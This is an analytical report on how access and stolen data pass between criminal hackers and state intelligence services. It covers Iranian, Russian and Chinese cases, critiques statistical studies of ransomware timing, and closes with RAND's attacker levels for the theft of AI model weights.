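In one case, access passed in the other direction, from Iranian hackers to ransomware crews. *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on US Organizations* (2024), an advisory by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, describes how the hackers worked.

The Iranian hackers, whom security companies call Pioneer Kitten or Fox Kitten, began by offering access on criminal markets. The FBI later found them working directly with affiliates of three ransomware groups: NoEscape, Ransomhouse and ALPHV. Affiliates are hackers who carry out attacks with a gang's ransomware for a share of the ransom. Besides providing access, the Iranians helped to lock victims' networks and plan the extortion.

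The hackers did not disclose their location in Iran to the ransomware crews, and were deliberately vague about their nationality. The crews therefore agreed to work with them without knowing about their government links.

The FBI treats the group's ransomware work as separate from its spying for Iran, which has included stealing technical secrets in Israel and Azerbaijan. The FBI doubts that the Iranian government approved the ransomware attacks, because the hackers worried about the government monitoring their cryptocurrency. This reasoning is fairly persuasive, because people on official business would have less need to hide their earnings from their own government.

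If the FBI is right, some of the Iranian state's hackers handed access to criminals for their own profit, not on the state's behalf. A responder who recognised the group's tools and then found ransomware would be right to suspect a handoff, but wrong to conclude that Iran had ordered the attack.

The same hackers have also disguised a political operation as extortion. In late 2020, in a campaign called Pay2Key, they published files stolen from Israeli organisations on a leak site, much as a ransomware group would. The FBI thinks the campaign was meant to undermine Israel's security, not to collect ransoms. When a group appears to switch from spying to extortion, the extortion may therefore be a cover.

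Google's inability to confirm the collaboration is only a mild reason to doubt it. The agencies knew what the hackers told their partners and what worried them about their money. They also published 14 bitcoin addresses linked to the hackers or their affiliates. So the FBI probably had evidence from outside the victims' networks, such as private messages, which a security company might never see.

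Talos suggests that an espionage group might also hand its access to a ransomware crew when it has finished with a network, hoping that the damage will hide what it did. Talos doesn't name a case, and a successful one would be very hard to recognise, since the victim would have little reason to look for anyone besides the ransomware crew.

### The cases compared

The table sorts the cases by the direction in which access passed. "Consent" means that whoever first gained access agreed to the handoff, whether or not they knew who would use the access.

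| Case | Direction | Consent | What passed | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC5174 and the MSS | Criminal to state, suspected | The hacker was willing to sell | Access to networks | Weak: attempted sales, but no known state buyer |
| Turla and Andromeda | Criminals to state | None; an expired domain | Access to infected computers | Strong for the reuse of infections; good for Turla's role |
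| Turla and Amadey | Criminals to state | Unknown; Turla may have paid or broken in | Access to Ukrainian military devices | Strong for the use; almost no evidence of the terms |
| Pioneer Kitten and ransomware crews | State-linked hackers to criminals | Yes, for a share of the ransoms | Access to networks, and help with extortion | Fairly strong for the handoff; little sign that Iran ordered it |
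| ShroudedSnooper and Storm-0842 | One state group to another | Yes, as part of its work | Access through web shells | Fairly strong: a repeated pattern |
| ToyMaker and Cactus | Criminals to criminals | Very probably; ToyMaker regularly supplies ransomware groups | Stolen passwords | Strong: reused passwords and a known supplier |

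## Statistical tests of whether ransomware follows state interests

If Russian ransomware gangs choose their targets or attack dates to suit the Russian state, their victims should differ from those of gangs elsewhere. Researchers can look for this difference in lists of thousands of victims.

In Lawfare's *‘Ransom War’ with Max Smeets*, the political scientist Max Smeets recalls that his field had published no international relations articles on ransomware when he began studying it. In an early study, *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks*, Nershi and Grossman (2022), then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that Russia-based gangs attacked more often before elections in large democracies, with no similar increase among other gangs, but this result is less certain than it sounds.

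### The victims and the gangs

Nershi and Grossman compiled their list of victims from ransomware gangs' leak sites. They visited the sites themselves between October 2021 and May 2022 and added a list from a security company, Dark Tracer. The combined list had 4,194 victims in 102 countries between May 2019 and May 2022. Only 421 victims appeared in both sources, so each source probably missed many, though the two may also have covered different months.

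Fifty-five gangs carried out the attacks. Nershi and Grossman classed eight as based in Russia, with 1,910 victims, and put the other 47, with 2,284 victims, in a comparison group. They do not explain how they classified the gangs, and in one test they count nine as based in Russia.

The comparison group also includes gangs of unknown origin, some of which may be Russian. Misclassifying Russian gangs this way would normally hide a real difference, because the test would partly compare Russian gangs with each other. But if analysts are quicker to call a gang Russian when its targets look political, the errors could create a false difference. Gangs are also hard to separate. DomainTools' *Mapping Hidden Alliances in Russian-Affiliated Ransomware* looked for overlaps in their staff, code and servers. Nershi said in SC Media's *Research bolsters evidence of potential connection between ransomware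 groups and Russian government* that the behaviour of a gang's affiliates is also hard to analyse separately.

The Russia-based gangs' victims were more often American organisations (58.9%, against 45.0% for the other gangs), government bodies (4.6% against 3.6%) and educational institutions (5.0% against 2.7%). The Russian government might welcome these differences, but a gang that wanted rich victims and already had English-speaking negotiators would also favour the United States.

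Nershi and Grossman expected Russia-based gangs to attack wealthier companies, reasoning that state support would give the gangs more resources. They found no reliable difference in assets, but they could match only 31% of the victims with company data.

### Attacks before elections

Elections suit this kind of test because gangs don't choose the date. Nershi and Grossman counted the daily attacks on six countries from February 2020 to April 2022. Ransomware was growing in this period, so attacks might have risen before an election anyway. The researchers therefore used regression, which separates the effects of several factors, to estimate how many extra attacks a country received when an election was coming up, after allowing for its usual number of attacks and for months when attacks were high everywhere.

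The researchers repeated the calculation for the other gangs. If criminals were only taking advantage of victims' willingness to pay quickly before a vote, those gangs should have become more active too.

The table gives both versions of the result, with 95% intervals in brackets, calculated here from the published standard errors. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no increase.

| Period before the election | Extra attacks per day, Russia-based gangs | Extra attacks per day, other gangs | Added chance of at least one attack that day, Russia-based gangs | Added chance of at least one attack that day, other gangs |
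|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.27 (0.08 to 0.45) | 0.21 (−0.22 to 0.65) | 6.9 points (0.4 to 13.4) | 4.5 points (−3.1 to 12.1) |
| Two months | 0.41 (0.25 to 0.57) | 0.22 (−0.09 to 0.54) | 10.2 points (5.3 to 15.1) | 2.6 points (−2.9 to 8.1) |
| Three months | 0.42 (0.15 to 0.68) | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.42) | 9.3 points (5.2 to 13.4) | 0.9 points (−3.6 to 5.4) |

Nershi and Grossman counted attacks, so their figure of 0.27 means about one extra attack every four days in each country. They mistakenly describe it as a 26.6% increase in the chance of an attack.

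The estimates for the other gangs are also positive, but too uncertain to rule out zero. Nershi and Grossman did not test whether the Russia-based gangs' increase was larger, which is the comparison that matters. A rough check, which treats the two estimates as independent, gives mixed results. Over three months, the gap in extra attacks is 0.24 a day, give or take 0.36, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap in the probability of at least one attack is 8.4 percentage points, give or take 6.1, which is harder to dismiss as chance. Both gaps are smallest in the final month, when an attack would do most to disrupt a vote.

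Even these margins are probably too narrow. Nershi and Grossman calculated their standard errors by grouping the data by country, which tends to exaggerate certainty when there are only six countries.

### Five elections

Only five of the six countries held an election in the period, since Britain had none. The five also provide less evidence than five separate trials would:

- **Canada and Germany** voted six days apart, in September 2021, so a single busy summer could have affected both.
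- **Canada's** prime minister called its election only 36 days before the vote. Gangs could not have been sure of the date two or three months ahead.
- **Italy's** was a presidential election, in which members of parliament and regional delegates vote. Ransomware could hardly have disrupted public voting, because there was none.
- **France** voted two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when much else was affecting Russian hackers.

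That leaves the American election of November 2020, which may account for much of the result. Russia-based gangs listed about one American victim a day, so 0.4 more a day would be an increase of about 40%. They listed a Canadian victim only about every nine days, so the same increase would bring Canada to nearly five times its usual number. Nershi and Grossman do not report the elections separately, so readers cannot tell which countries produced the average.

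The American increase could also have a cause unrelated to state interests. Conti appeared in July 2020, just before the three-month period began. A large new gang with mostly American victims would have raised the American count by much more than a correction based on all six countries allows for. The counts for the other gangs, which exclude Conti, would not have shown this increase.

The types of victim do not suggest an attack on democracy either. Attacks on government bodies rose slightly, by about 0.03 a day one month before an election. Attacks on media, finance, energy and utility companies fell over the three months, and most of the increase was in other industries. Nershi and Grossman think this tentatively supports a "spillover", in which hackers the state had hired for election operations reused their methods to make money. But ordinary companies would also make up most of the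 extra victims if the gangs were simply busier.

A single attack can look more political than the averages do. In 2019, hackers who had been inside Louisiana government computers for four months waited until six days before the state elections to launch their ransomware. They may have wanted to disrupt the elections, or they may have expected frightened officials to pay.

### Companies that left Russia

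After the invasion of Ukraine, companies that withdrew from Russia or suspended operations there were more likely to suffer ransomware attacks, which Nershi and Grossman suggest may have been retaliation. This result comes from a later version of their paper, summarised in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Paper*. The 2022 draft contains no test on these companies.

The summary gives no effect size or margin of error, and does not describe the companies used for comparison. The missing description is a serious gap because the companies that announced their departure were often large, famous Western firms, which gangs would want to attack anyway. A fair test would compare them with similar firms that stayed, or with their own record before the war. The data end on 30 April 2022, about nine weeks after the invasion, so the number of attacks was probably small.

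Nershi and Grossman also found that daily attacks fell after the invasion, and suggested that Russia might have enlisted ransomware operators for its campaign against Ukraine. There are other possible explanations for the fall. DomainTools believes that many groups, including Trickbot, reduced or suspended their work after the REvil arrests in January while they assessed the risk. Conti was also dealing with the leak of its own messages. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis describes a lack of major ransomware attacks in the war itself, though enlisted hackers could have been doing other work.

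Attacks rose before elections and fell after the invasion, and Nershi and Grossman offer Russian influence as a possible reason for both. Explaining opposite changes this way risks attributing every change to the state. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to say in advance which changes they expect Russian influence to cause.

### Patriotism, opportunity and missing victims

Hackers can respond to political events without orders from a state. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022), a study of low-level hackers, found that attacks that deface websites or flood them with traffic surged after Russia's invasion of Ukraine but returned to their earlier level within weeks. Shared anger or excitement seems enough to explain such a surge.

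Fear of the police can also make criminals' choice of victims look political, even without instructions from an intelligence service. The criminal shop Genesis Market sold access to infected devices in nearly every country but had no Russian victims. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023), which examined the shop's listings, attributes this to Russian police practice, because officers do not investigate unless a Russian victim complains.

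Opportunity also affects when gangs attack. Clop, one of the two most active gangs of 2023, carried out most of its attacks that year in June and July, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *2023 RTF Global Ransomware Incident Map*. If a large country had held an election that August, Clop's attacks could have been mistaken for election interference.

Victims who pay quickly never reach a leak site, so the data over-represent those who refuse or delay. This bias matters if the share who refuse changes over time. For example, a public body might be less willing to pay just before an election, and a gang would then list more victims without attacking more. Payment records can't easily fill the gap. *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022), a study of ransom payments, acknowledges that criminals and many victims want to hide them.

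The dates are uncertain too, because a gang may name a victim weeks after the break-in or name many at once. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Ransomware Annual Report 2023* (2024) attributes an apparent jump in September 2023 to two groups that posted large batches of victims.

### Holidays and birthdays

Nershi has since tried a different approach, described in her April 2026 talk *Three Models of State Control over Cybercriminal Proxies*, which covered 13,250 ransomware attacks in 17 countries from 2020 to 2025. Groups linked to Russia were less active on Russian holidays, which she takes as a sign that they work semi-independently under the state's protection. Operations linked to North Korea slowed on the birthdays of the ruling Kim family and mainly hit South Korea. A group linked to Iran began attacking mostly Israeli targets within days of a major escalation between Iran and Israel, and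 continued through religious holidays.

The abstract gives no effect sizes and does not mention elections, so it neither repeats nor contradicts the earlier result. Holidays are probably better evidence of where hackers live than of whom they work for, since a self-employed hacker in Moscow and an FSB clerk both take New Year off.

### How many handoffs stay hidden

Known handoffs are a tiny part of the record of cybercrime. GuidePoint Security counted 4,519 victims on leak sites in 2023 alone. But nobody knows what share of handoffs becomes public, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that number:

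*Total handoffs = publicly known handoffs ÷ share of handoffs that become public*

Suppose that two of the 13,250 attacks in Nershi's newer data led to publicly known handoffs. This counts the Academi and Bellingcat episodes in the Conti chats, which is generous because delivery is unproven in both. Suppose also that one victim in twenty, or about 660, held files that a state would want, and that handoffs came only from those victims.

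| Share of handoffs that become public | Total handoffs | Share of all attacks | Share of attacks on victims with files a state would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 0.015% | 0.3% |
| One in ten | 20 | 0.15% | 3% |
| One in a hundred | 200 | 1.5% | 30% |

Handoffs would be a small share of all attacks in every row. But for a victim with valuable secrets, the risk ranges from negligible to nearly one in three, and the public record is not enough to determine which end is closer to the truth.

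Even if the number of known handoffs should be zero, as a sceptic might argue, there could still have been hidden ones. If each handoff had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would be a 5% chance that none had come to light even after almost 300. If each had a 10% chance, the equivalent number would be 28.

The other assumptions matter less. Some attacks involve no data theft, so they can't lead to a handoff of files. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) collects sources whose estimates of the share that do involve theft range from 30% to 96%. If the share is 30%, the 1.5% in the table rises to 5%. Attacks missing from the data would lower the percentages.

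Errors in the known cases matter more because the calculation multiplies them. If the hackers never passed on the Bellingcat files, the last row includes 100 handoffs that didn't happen.

Some handoffs are also more likely than others to become public. Outsiders usually learn of one because a hacker travelled abroad, a gang's members fell out, or police seized a server. Researchers also look hardest at victims with obvious political value, so they would probably overlook a gang that passed on an airline's booking records. The known cases are therefore likely to involve careless criminals and conspicuous targets, and they can't show what the unknown cases are like, even if their number is scaled up to estimate the total.

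### Victim lists and stolen files

Nershi and Grossman's method cannot show whether a gang gives stolen files to an intelligence service. It uses leak sites, which record who was attacked and roughly when, and a service would collect the files afterwards. Two gangs with identical victims and dates would produce the same result even if one sent every stolen file to the FSB and the other sent nothing.

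Their data can therefore provide some evidence of political alignment, meaning whether gangs behave in ways that suit a state. Chatham House (2026) notes that Google, Microsoft and Recorded Future also use signs such as timing and choice of target to identify possible proxies, but generally avoid claiming that a state is giving the orders. Such signs are even weaker evidence of a transfer, because an agency could take an interest in files months after a gang stole them for ordinary criminal reasons, which would not affect the timing or target of the attack.

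A handoff could even keep a victim out of the leak-site data. An agency reading the victim's files would usually want the theft kept secret, and it might ask the gang not to publicize the attack.

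## Why a state would use criminals, and what it risks

Researchers have written a good deal about why a state would rely on criminal hackers, but much less about why a hacker would trust a spy agency. Lists of victims cannot explain either choice.

### Delegation, orchestration and sanctioning

In *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), Tim Maurer, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts relationships between states and hackers into three categories by how much control the state has. Mannan (2020) explains the categories in *Projecting Power*, a review of the book.

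In delegation, the state gives others a task but keeps tight control of them. Maurer's model case is US Cyber Command, whose contractors' staff need top-secret clearances and may not work remotely. In orchestration, the state supports hackers who already share its aims. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the armed forces, gave resources to hackers who had worked independently, and hackers acting for it later got into the systems of a dam near New York. In sanctioning, the state permits an attack. In 2007 a pro-Russian youth movement flooded Estonian websites with traffic after Estonia moved a Soviet statue, and Maurer argues that Russia knowingly let it happen.

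*Why the Russian Government Turns a Blind Eye to Cybercriminals* (Maurer, 2018) describes how a state's tolerance of criminal hackers can turn into recruitment, with Belan as the main example.

The categories fit handoffs imperfectly, because Maurer counts someone as a proxy only if a state knowingly enables the hacking. The break-ins that Chinese agencies allegedly ordered from i-Soon are close to delegation. But a thief who steals first and then writes to an embassy is not a proxy, and neither are criminals whose botnet a spy agency secretly uses. The categories also describe how much control a state has over hackers, not whether it receives anything from them. The attackers in Estonia, for example, stole nothing that Russia could have received.

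Weber (2018), in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, objects that delegation and orchestration overlap, because American contractors must be citizens and probably also share their government's aims. Belan is harder to place in this scheme because he had no known contract or political cause. The risk of extradition and the chance to make money probably tied him to the FSB.

### The comparison with privateers

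In *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering* (2015), the political scientist Florian Egloff compares some hackers to privateers, private ships that governments licensed to attack enemy trade in wartime. Henry III of England offered his first licences in 1243, in return for half the profits. Egloff explains that privateers, unlike pirates, had a state's authority, though many captains worked as both.

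Privateers were hard to control. Sir Walter Raleigh went on looting after England made peace with Spain, and James I eventually had him executed. In *Cybersecurity and Non-State Actors* (2018), Egloff cites a historian's complaint that Sir Francis Drake broke off the pursuit of the Spanish Armada to capture a rich ship. Egloff sees the same problem in the Yahoo case, where Belan's frauds endangered a valuable spying operation.

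Egloff also argues that such arrangements reinforce themselves. Officials who profit from them defend them, and other criminals seek the same protection when they see it is available. When Britain turned against piracy in the early 18th century, it had to replace colonial officials and take cases away from colonial courts that the pirates' friends had compromised. If he is right, a Russian government that wanted to stop using criminals would meet resistance from its own officers.

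Egloff calls the Yahoo case a privateering arrangement, Roman Seleznev a pirate with political support, and Bogachev both pirate and privateer. The evidence does not fully support the label for Bogachev, since Egloff notes that Bogachev's precise relationship with the state is not publicly documented.

The comparison also has limits. A king licensed privateers openly and took a share of what they captured, whereas a modern state usually gets a hacker's help in return for ignoring his crimes. A secret arrangement lets the state disown the hacker, but it leaves him without written rules about whom he may rob.

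The end of privateering gives little reason to expect states to stop using criminal hackers. Britain pressed for abolition in 1856 because it had a huge merchant fleet to protect, and the ban worked largely because the countries that signed it closed their ports to privateers, who could then sell what they had taken only at home. Hackers can sell stolen data without a port, and Russia has fewer large companies to protect than the countries its criminals steal from.

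### Recorded Future's "Dark Covenant"

Recorded Future has published three reports on what it calls a "dark covenant" between Russian criminals and the state. In 2021, the company described a long-standing and mostly unspoken understanding. In 2023, it found that the war in Ukraine had deepened the state's ties with gangs that pledged allegiance to the Kremlin. In 2025, it argued that Russia had moved from tolerating criminals to managing them, and protected them according to their political value.

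Recorded Future's best evidence is the raid on Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange that criminals used to launder money. In October 2024, about a week after American and European authorities seized its servers, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of $16 million in roubles. Recorded Future thinks a week was too short to prepare such a large operation, so the Russian authorities had probably been watching the business for some time. That is persuasive evidence that they knew about the business, but it doesn't show that they had a bargain with anyone.

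Recorded Future's report is less consistent about handoffs. Its key findings say that leaked messages show "direct, tasking-level coordination" with Russian intelligence, but its main text calls the evidence of tasking in the Conti and Trickbot chats anecdotal. The report also says it "seems the Russian government did receive files from Academi", the military contractor that Conti hacked in 2020. Proof of that would show a delivery, which the Conti messages do not, but the report cites no message or document to support the claim.

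### What the state gains

Criminals can make up for a shortage of skilled staff. A Russian hacker told the journalist Daniil Turovsky that the FSB's Center for Information Security had so few technical staff that it often brought in outsiders, and hid some in safe houses. Sergei Mikhailov, then the center's deputy head, told a Recorded Future source in the early 2010s that the FSB lacked technical experts. Dokuchaev, the officer who gave Baratov his orders, was reportedly a payment-card thief before the FSB recruited him under threat of prosecution.

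People normally delegate work to specialists, but Canfil (2016) argues in *Honing Cyber Attribution* that if states have the best hackers, they must have some other reason to use outsiders. One possible reason is that an agency has excellent hackers but not enough of them. Another is that a criminal may already have access to a defence supplier's network, and can immediately offer what a better hacker might need months to get.

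Deniability is another reason to use criminals, but it conflicts with control. Mannan explains that under international law, a state is responsible for hackers who act on its instructions or under its control. Orders and payments help the state direct a hacker, but they also make its role easier to prove. An agency that only buys what criminals have already stolen leaves less evidence, but it is limited to what they have.

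Criminals are also cheap to hire, as Baratov's prices showed. They train themselves, buy their own servers and make their living from other victims. Maurer's book adds a defensive motive, since hackers who work with a government may be less likely to attack it.

### What the hacker can hide

A state that uses a criminal hacker faces what economists call a principal-agent problem. The state (the principal) has difficulty getting the hacker (the agent) to act in its interest because it can't fully watch what he does. The problem is unusually serious with stolen data because the hacker can deliver everything he promised and still keep a copy.

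A criminal hacker who gives stolen data to an intelligence service can keep a copy and sell it to a rival service, or to other criminals who use it so carelessly that the victim discovers the theft. He can also rely on the state's protection to take risks he would otherwise avoid, or run frauds that attract the police. The intelligence officer he works with may not learn of any of this until an American court unseals an indictment.

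Criminal recruits may also bring poor discipline. As an example, Egloff cites some intrusions that Canada traced to Russian intelligence because operators had used the operation's servers for personal business and ordinary criminal malware had infected the developers' computers. Staff with no criminal past could have made the same mistakes, though.

The problem can also arise between the state and its own officers. Egloff points out that Dokuchaev and Sushchin paid Baratov to break into accounts at Russian email providers, even though Russian law already let the FSB read those accounts. They may have wanted to avoid alerting the providers. But an officer with a private scheme would also have reason to avoid official channels, because a formal request would leave a record inside the FSB.

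Konstantin Kozlovsky, the jailed leader of the Lurk gang, which robbed mainly Russian victims, makes a more extreme claim. He says Dokuchaev ordered the gang to attack targets inside Russia, and has suggested that this let the FSB make more arrests and gain authority. Nobody has confirmed this. Kozlovsky is also a doubtful witness because he claims to have hacked the US Democratic Party for the FSB, while American prosecutors charged GRU officers with that crime.

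Ruslan Stoyanov, a former police investigator jailed in the same treason affair as Dokuchaev, warned in letters to the press that hackers the state had encouraged could turn against Russia, and that investigating them would implicate officials. Egloff gives this account little weight by itself because Stoyanov's motives are unclear. The warning is still plausible, because a hacker who knows what his handler asked him to steal can use that knowledge to threaten the handler.

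### How a state can control a criminal

The simplest way for a state to control criminal hackers is to threaten them with arrest. In 2002 a Russian hacking magazine published an account by a man who called himself UFO. He wrote that after police arrested him for writing password-stealing malware, someone linked to the security services read the expert report on his case, met him in a Moscow restaurant and offered him well-paid work finding security flaws, which he accepted.

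Protection works in a similar way, because the state can withdraw it. Russia sometimes extends it abroad. When Dutch police arrested the Russian hacker Vladimir Drinkman in 2012 at America's request, Russia filed a competing extradition request, which at least delayed his transfer. But Russia objects to most American arrests of its citizens, so its request is not evidence that Drinkman had worked for the Russian state.

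Family ties may create trust that threats and money cannot, as they may have for Yakubets. They also make it harder to punish a hacker who misbehaves, because his relatives may be powerful enough to protect him from the agency.

Payment on delivery, which Baratov accepted, stops a hacker from taking money for nothing. It does not stop him from selling a second copy. He will be tempted to do so whenever

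*price of the second copy > chance of discovery × what he would lose*

Suppose a second buyer offers $50,000 and the FSB has a one in ten chance of finding out. The hacker has reason to refuse only if being found out would lose him something he values at more than $500,000. For Belan, who faced American charges, the FSB's protection could easily have been worth that much. Baratov lived in Canada and didn't know the FSB was his customer, so he had almost nothing to lose except future orders.

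### Why stolen secrets are hard to sell

The hacker has to worry about the state as well. A seller with no contacts faces three difficulties.

The seller has to prove that he has something valuable without giving it away. A buyer who has read a secret no longer needs to pay for it. This is often called Arrow's information paradox, after the economist Kenneth Arrow. A thief with a large database can show a few hundred records and hold back the rest, but a thief whose only secret is the name of a spy cannot show a sample. Access is also hard to demonstrate, because a buyer who tests a password is already inside. Baratov's screenshots were one way to prove access without handing over the password.

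The thief also has to find a buyer. A state secret may interest only a few agencies, and none of them openly recruits thieves. The person who answers his offer may be an undercover police officer. Wagenius could not be sure that the address he wrote to belonged to an intelligence service.

A real intelligence officer may take the stolen data or access and refuse to pay, or threaten to expose the seller unless he steals more, and the seller can't complain to a court.

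Even the risk of meeting the police can make an offer unattractive. If every genuine buyer would pay, approaching one makes sense only when

*chance the buyer is genuine × price > chance he is not × cost of arrest*

If the price is $100,000 and the thief considers arrest as bad as losing $1 million, he needs to be at least 91% sure that the buyer is genuine. If he is only 50% sure, his expected loss is equivalent to $450,000. Raising the price to $1 million lowers the required confidence to 50%, so strangers are more likely to approach a state when they have something exceptionally valuable to sell.

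All three difficulties are smaller when the hacker and the officer have dealt with each other before. The officer can judge a new offer by the quality of earlier ones, so the hacker has to reveal less. The hacker knows whom he is dealing with. An officer who expects further deliveries also has a reason to pay for the current one.

But the officer probably also knows the hacker's name and address, and may be able to have him arrested. Such a contact makes a handoff more likely but leaves the hacker less able to demand a good price. In Russia he may get only his continued freedom. Recorded Future thinks Russian criminals most likely pay the security services for protection, and the services also ask them for data or attacks. Conti's leaders seem to have done unpaid favours for an "office", which would fit such an arrangement better than a sale.

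### Four countries compared

| Country | Who does the hacking | How the state controls them | Private profit | Handoff from criminals to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Independent criminals, some recruited under threat | Arrest, protection, personal ties | Crime is their main income | Alleged in detail in the Yahoo case; elsewhere mostly inferred |
| China | Commercial firms and freelancers | Contracts and repeat orders | Fees, sales of data stolen on speculation, some ordinary crime | Alleged sales by i-Soon, an established contractor |
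| North Korea | State hackers, some employed by front companies | Managers and political supervisors | Little known; they steal money for the government | None needed, because they already work for the state |
| Iran | Hackers with state support | Money and shared aims | Selling access to ransomware crews | The best-known case runs the other way |

These are tendencies, and each country has exceptions. The table also reflects what American prosecutors and Western security companies have chosen to publish.

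North Korea's hackers seem to work under the closest supervision. The company Chosun Expo began as a joint venture between North and South Korea, but the South later withdrew. According to an American criminal complaint that Mannan summarises, it became a front for the North Korean government and employed Park Jin Hyok. Prosecutors accuse Park of conspiring with the hackers who tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and got away with $81 million. A manager oversaw the company's staff and a political attaché monitored them. The company also did ordinary programming for paying clients. Mannan calls it a proxy, but such close supervision makes it look more like a government office with a commercial name.

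In Maurer's account, China moved through all three of his categories, tolerating independent hackers under Jiang Zemin, supporting them under Hu Jintao, and turning to delegation under Xi Jinping after 2013. i-Soon's contracts fit the last stage, but its alleged habit of stealing data and then looking for a bureau to buy it does not. Contracts may have given Chinese agencies control over the work they ordered but not over the firm's other work.

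Iran has a similar problem with less formal partners. Maurer describes the government paying and coordinating students who had previously hacked on their own. Shared political aims may make such people willing to attack the state's enemies, but they can still earn money on the side, as the Iranian hackers who worked with ransomware crews did.

### Tolerated or used?

A sceptic can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that handoffs are common. On this view, most Russian criminals have no dealings with an intelligence service. The government ignores them because they rob foreigners, and occasionally an officer takes a bribe or asks for a favour. Misha Glenny, a writer on cybercrime whom Maurer quotes, says the FSB knows very well what the criminals are doing and doesn't mind, provided their victims are abroad.

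There is good evidence for this kind of tolerance. In 2012 Russian police quickly arrested eight men who had stolen about $4 million from several dozen banks, including Russian ones. According to Recorded Future, since May 2024 ransomware groups have also barred attacks on BRICS countries, such as China and India, as well as on former Soviet states. Criminals can obey rules like these without speaking to an officer.

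People who have no use for stolen secrets can also protect criminal hackers. A researcher cited by Recorded Future claims that a member of the Russian parliament took private flights to Dubai with members of Conti. If so, he may have been interested in their money or friendship.

Recorded Future's theory of a managed market is difficult to test against this view, because it can explain almost any outcome. If the police leave a gang alone, the gang must be useful. If they arrest its members and soon release them, the state is keeping its hold over them. If they jail them, the gang has stopped being worth the trouble. Different evidence would be needed to choose between the two accounts:

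| Evidence | If the state merely tolerates criminals | If it regularly uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the police spare | Anyone who avoids Russian victims or pays bribes | Gangs that supply useful material, even compared with equally rich gangs that don't |
| What officers ask for | Money, or nothing | Particular files, accounts or access |
| What happens after a refusal | Nothing, if the bribes continue | Arrest or harassment |
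| Where stolen files turn up | With criminals and on leak sites | With an intelligence service, before any public leak |

The public record offers only scattered evidence for the right-hand column. The Yahoo indictment describes officers asking for particular accounts and reading the mail, and the Conti messages contain what look like a few requests. No published study compares how the state treated gangs that helped it with how it treated similar gangs that did not, and outsiders would rarely see evidence of a refusal.

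The sceptic is therefore probably right about most criminals. But a state can tolerate thousands of hackers and still use one occasionally, and tolerating them makes this easier. When one of them breaks into something the state wants, an officer can visit him, and he will have good reasons to cooperate.

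## AI weights: what threat assessments assume and what incidents show

AI companies decide how heavily to guard their models' weights partly by asking who might try to steal them. They usually place states at a higher level of danger than criminals. Handoffs fit this scheme badly because one group steals the weights and another ends up using them.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 methods that could help someone steal weights and sorts attackers into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of AI companies.

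| Level | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
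| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

Each attacker level has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. SL3 should stop a crime syndicate, and SL4 should stop a routine operation by a state's hackers.

RAND's definitions do not mention criminals working for a state. But RAND classifies an operation by its resources and treats its examples as illustrations, so a gang that received $10 million and a hundred helpers from an intelligence service would count as OC4.

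Smaller favours from a state are harder to place on RAND's scale. Belan, the main hacker in the Yahoo case, had only a few known partners, which suggests OC3 at most. But he allegedly had the FSB's protection and inside information about its investigations, and RAND lists "legal cover" among the state resources available at OC4. RAND acknowledges that a single scale is a simplification and advises companies to adjust their defences if they expect an attacker who doesn't match one of the levels.

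### What a state could lend to criminals

RAND also estimated the chance that a single operation at each level would succeed with each method. It gave OC3 and OC4 the same score for 14 of the 38 methods. Two of these are bribery and extortion, which RAND thinks would work 60–80% of the time at either level. A gang would therefore need little help from a state to corrupt an employee.

The difference is largest for the six methods in the table. The last column is an inference from the earlier cases and is not part of RAND's assessment.

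| Method | Chance of success at OC3 | Chance of success at OC4 | Could a state lend it to criminals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large supply of zero-day exploits | 20–40% | 60–80% | Yes, by giving them the exploits |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 20–40% | 60–80% | Yes, by passing on passwords or plans it overhears |
| Finding less secure copies of sensitive data | 40–60% | Over 80% | Yes, by telling them where to look |
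| Getting an agent hired by the company | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Yes, if the agent lets them in |
| Putting pressure on the company through other organisations | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Only indirectly |
| Getting past physical access controls | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Hardly, since it takes trained people on the spot |

A state could lend a gang at least four of these without sending it any money or staff. The group would still look like a criminal gang with ten members and a modest budget.

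RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose attackers had more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the attack method it counters. Defences aimed specifically at planted employees would therefore normally begin at SL4, although RAND's experts used their judgement to make exceptions. A company could meet SL3 in full and still be exposed to criminals whose contact in an intelligence service had got someone hired there.

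The percentages are rough summaries of expert opinion from 2024, and "success" means only that the method brought the attacker closer to the weights. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic security, so the chances against a well-defended AI company should be lower.

But the estimates are for one attempt. If a state encouraged five gangs and each had an independent 20% chance of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one would succeed is about two in three. The true figure would probably be lower, because a defence that stops one gang is likely to stop others too.

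### Changes since 2024

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. RAND considers this knowledge much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

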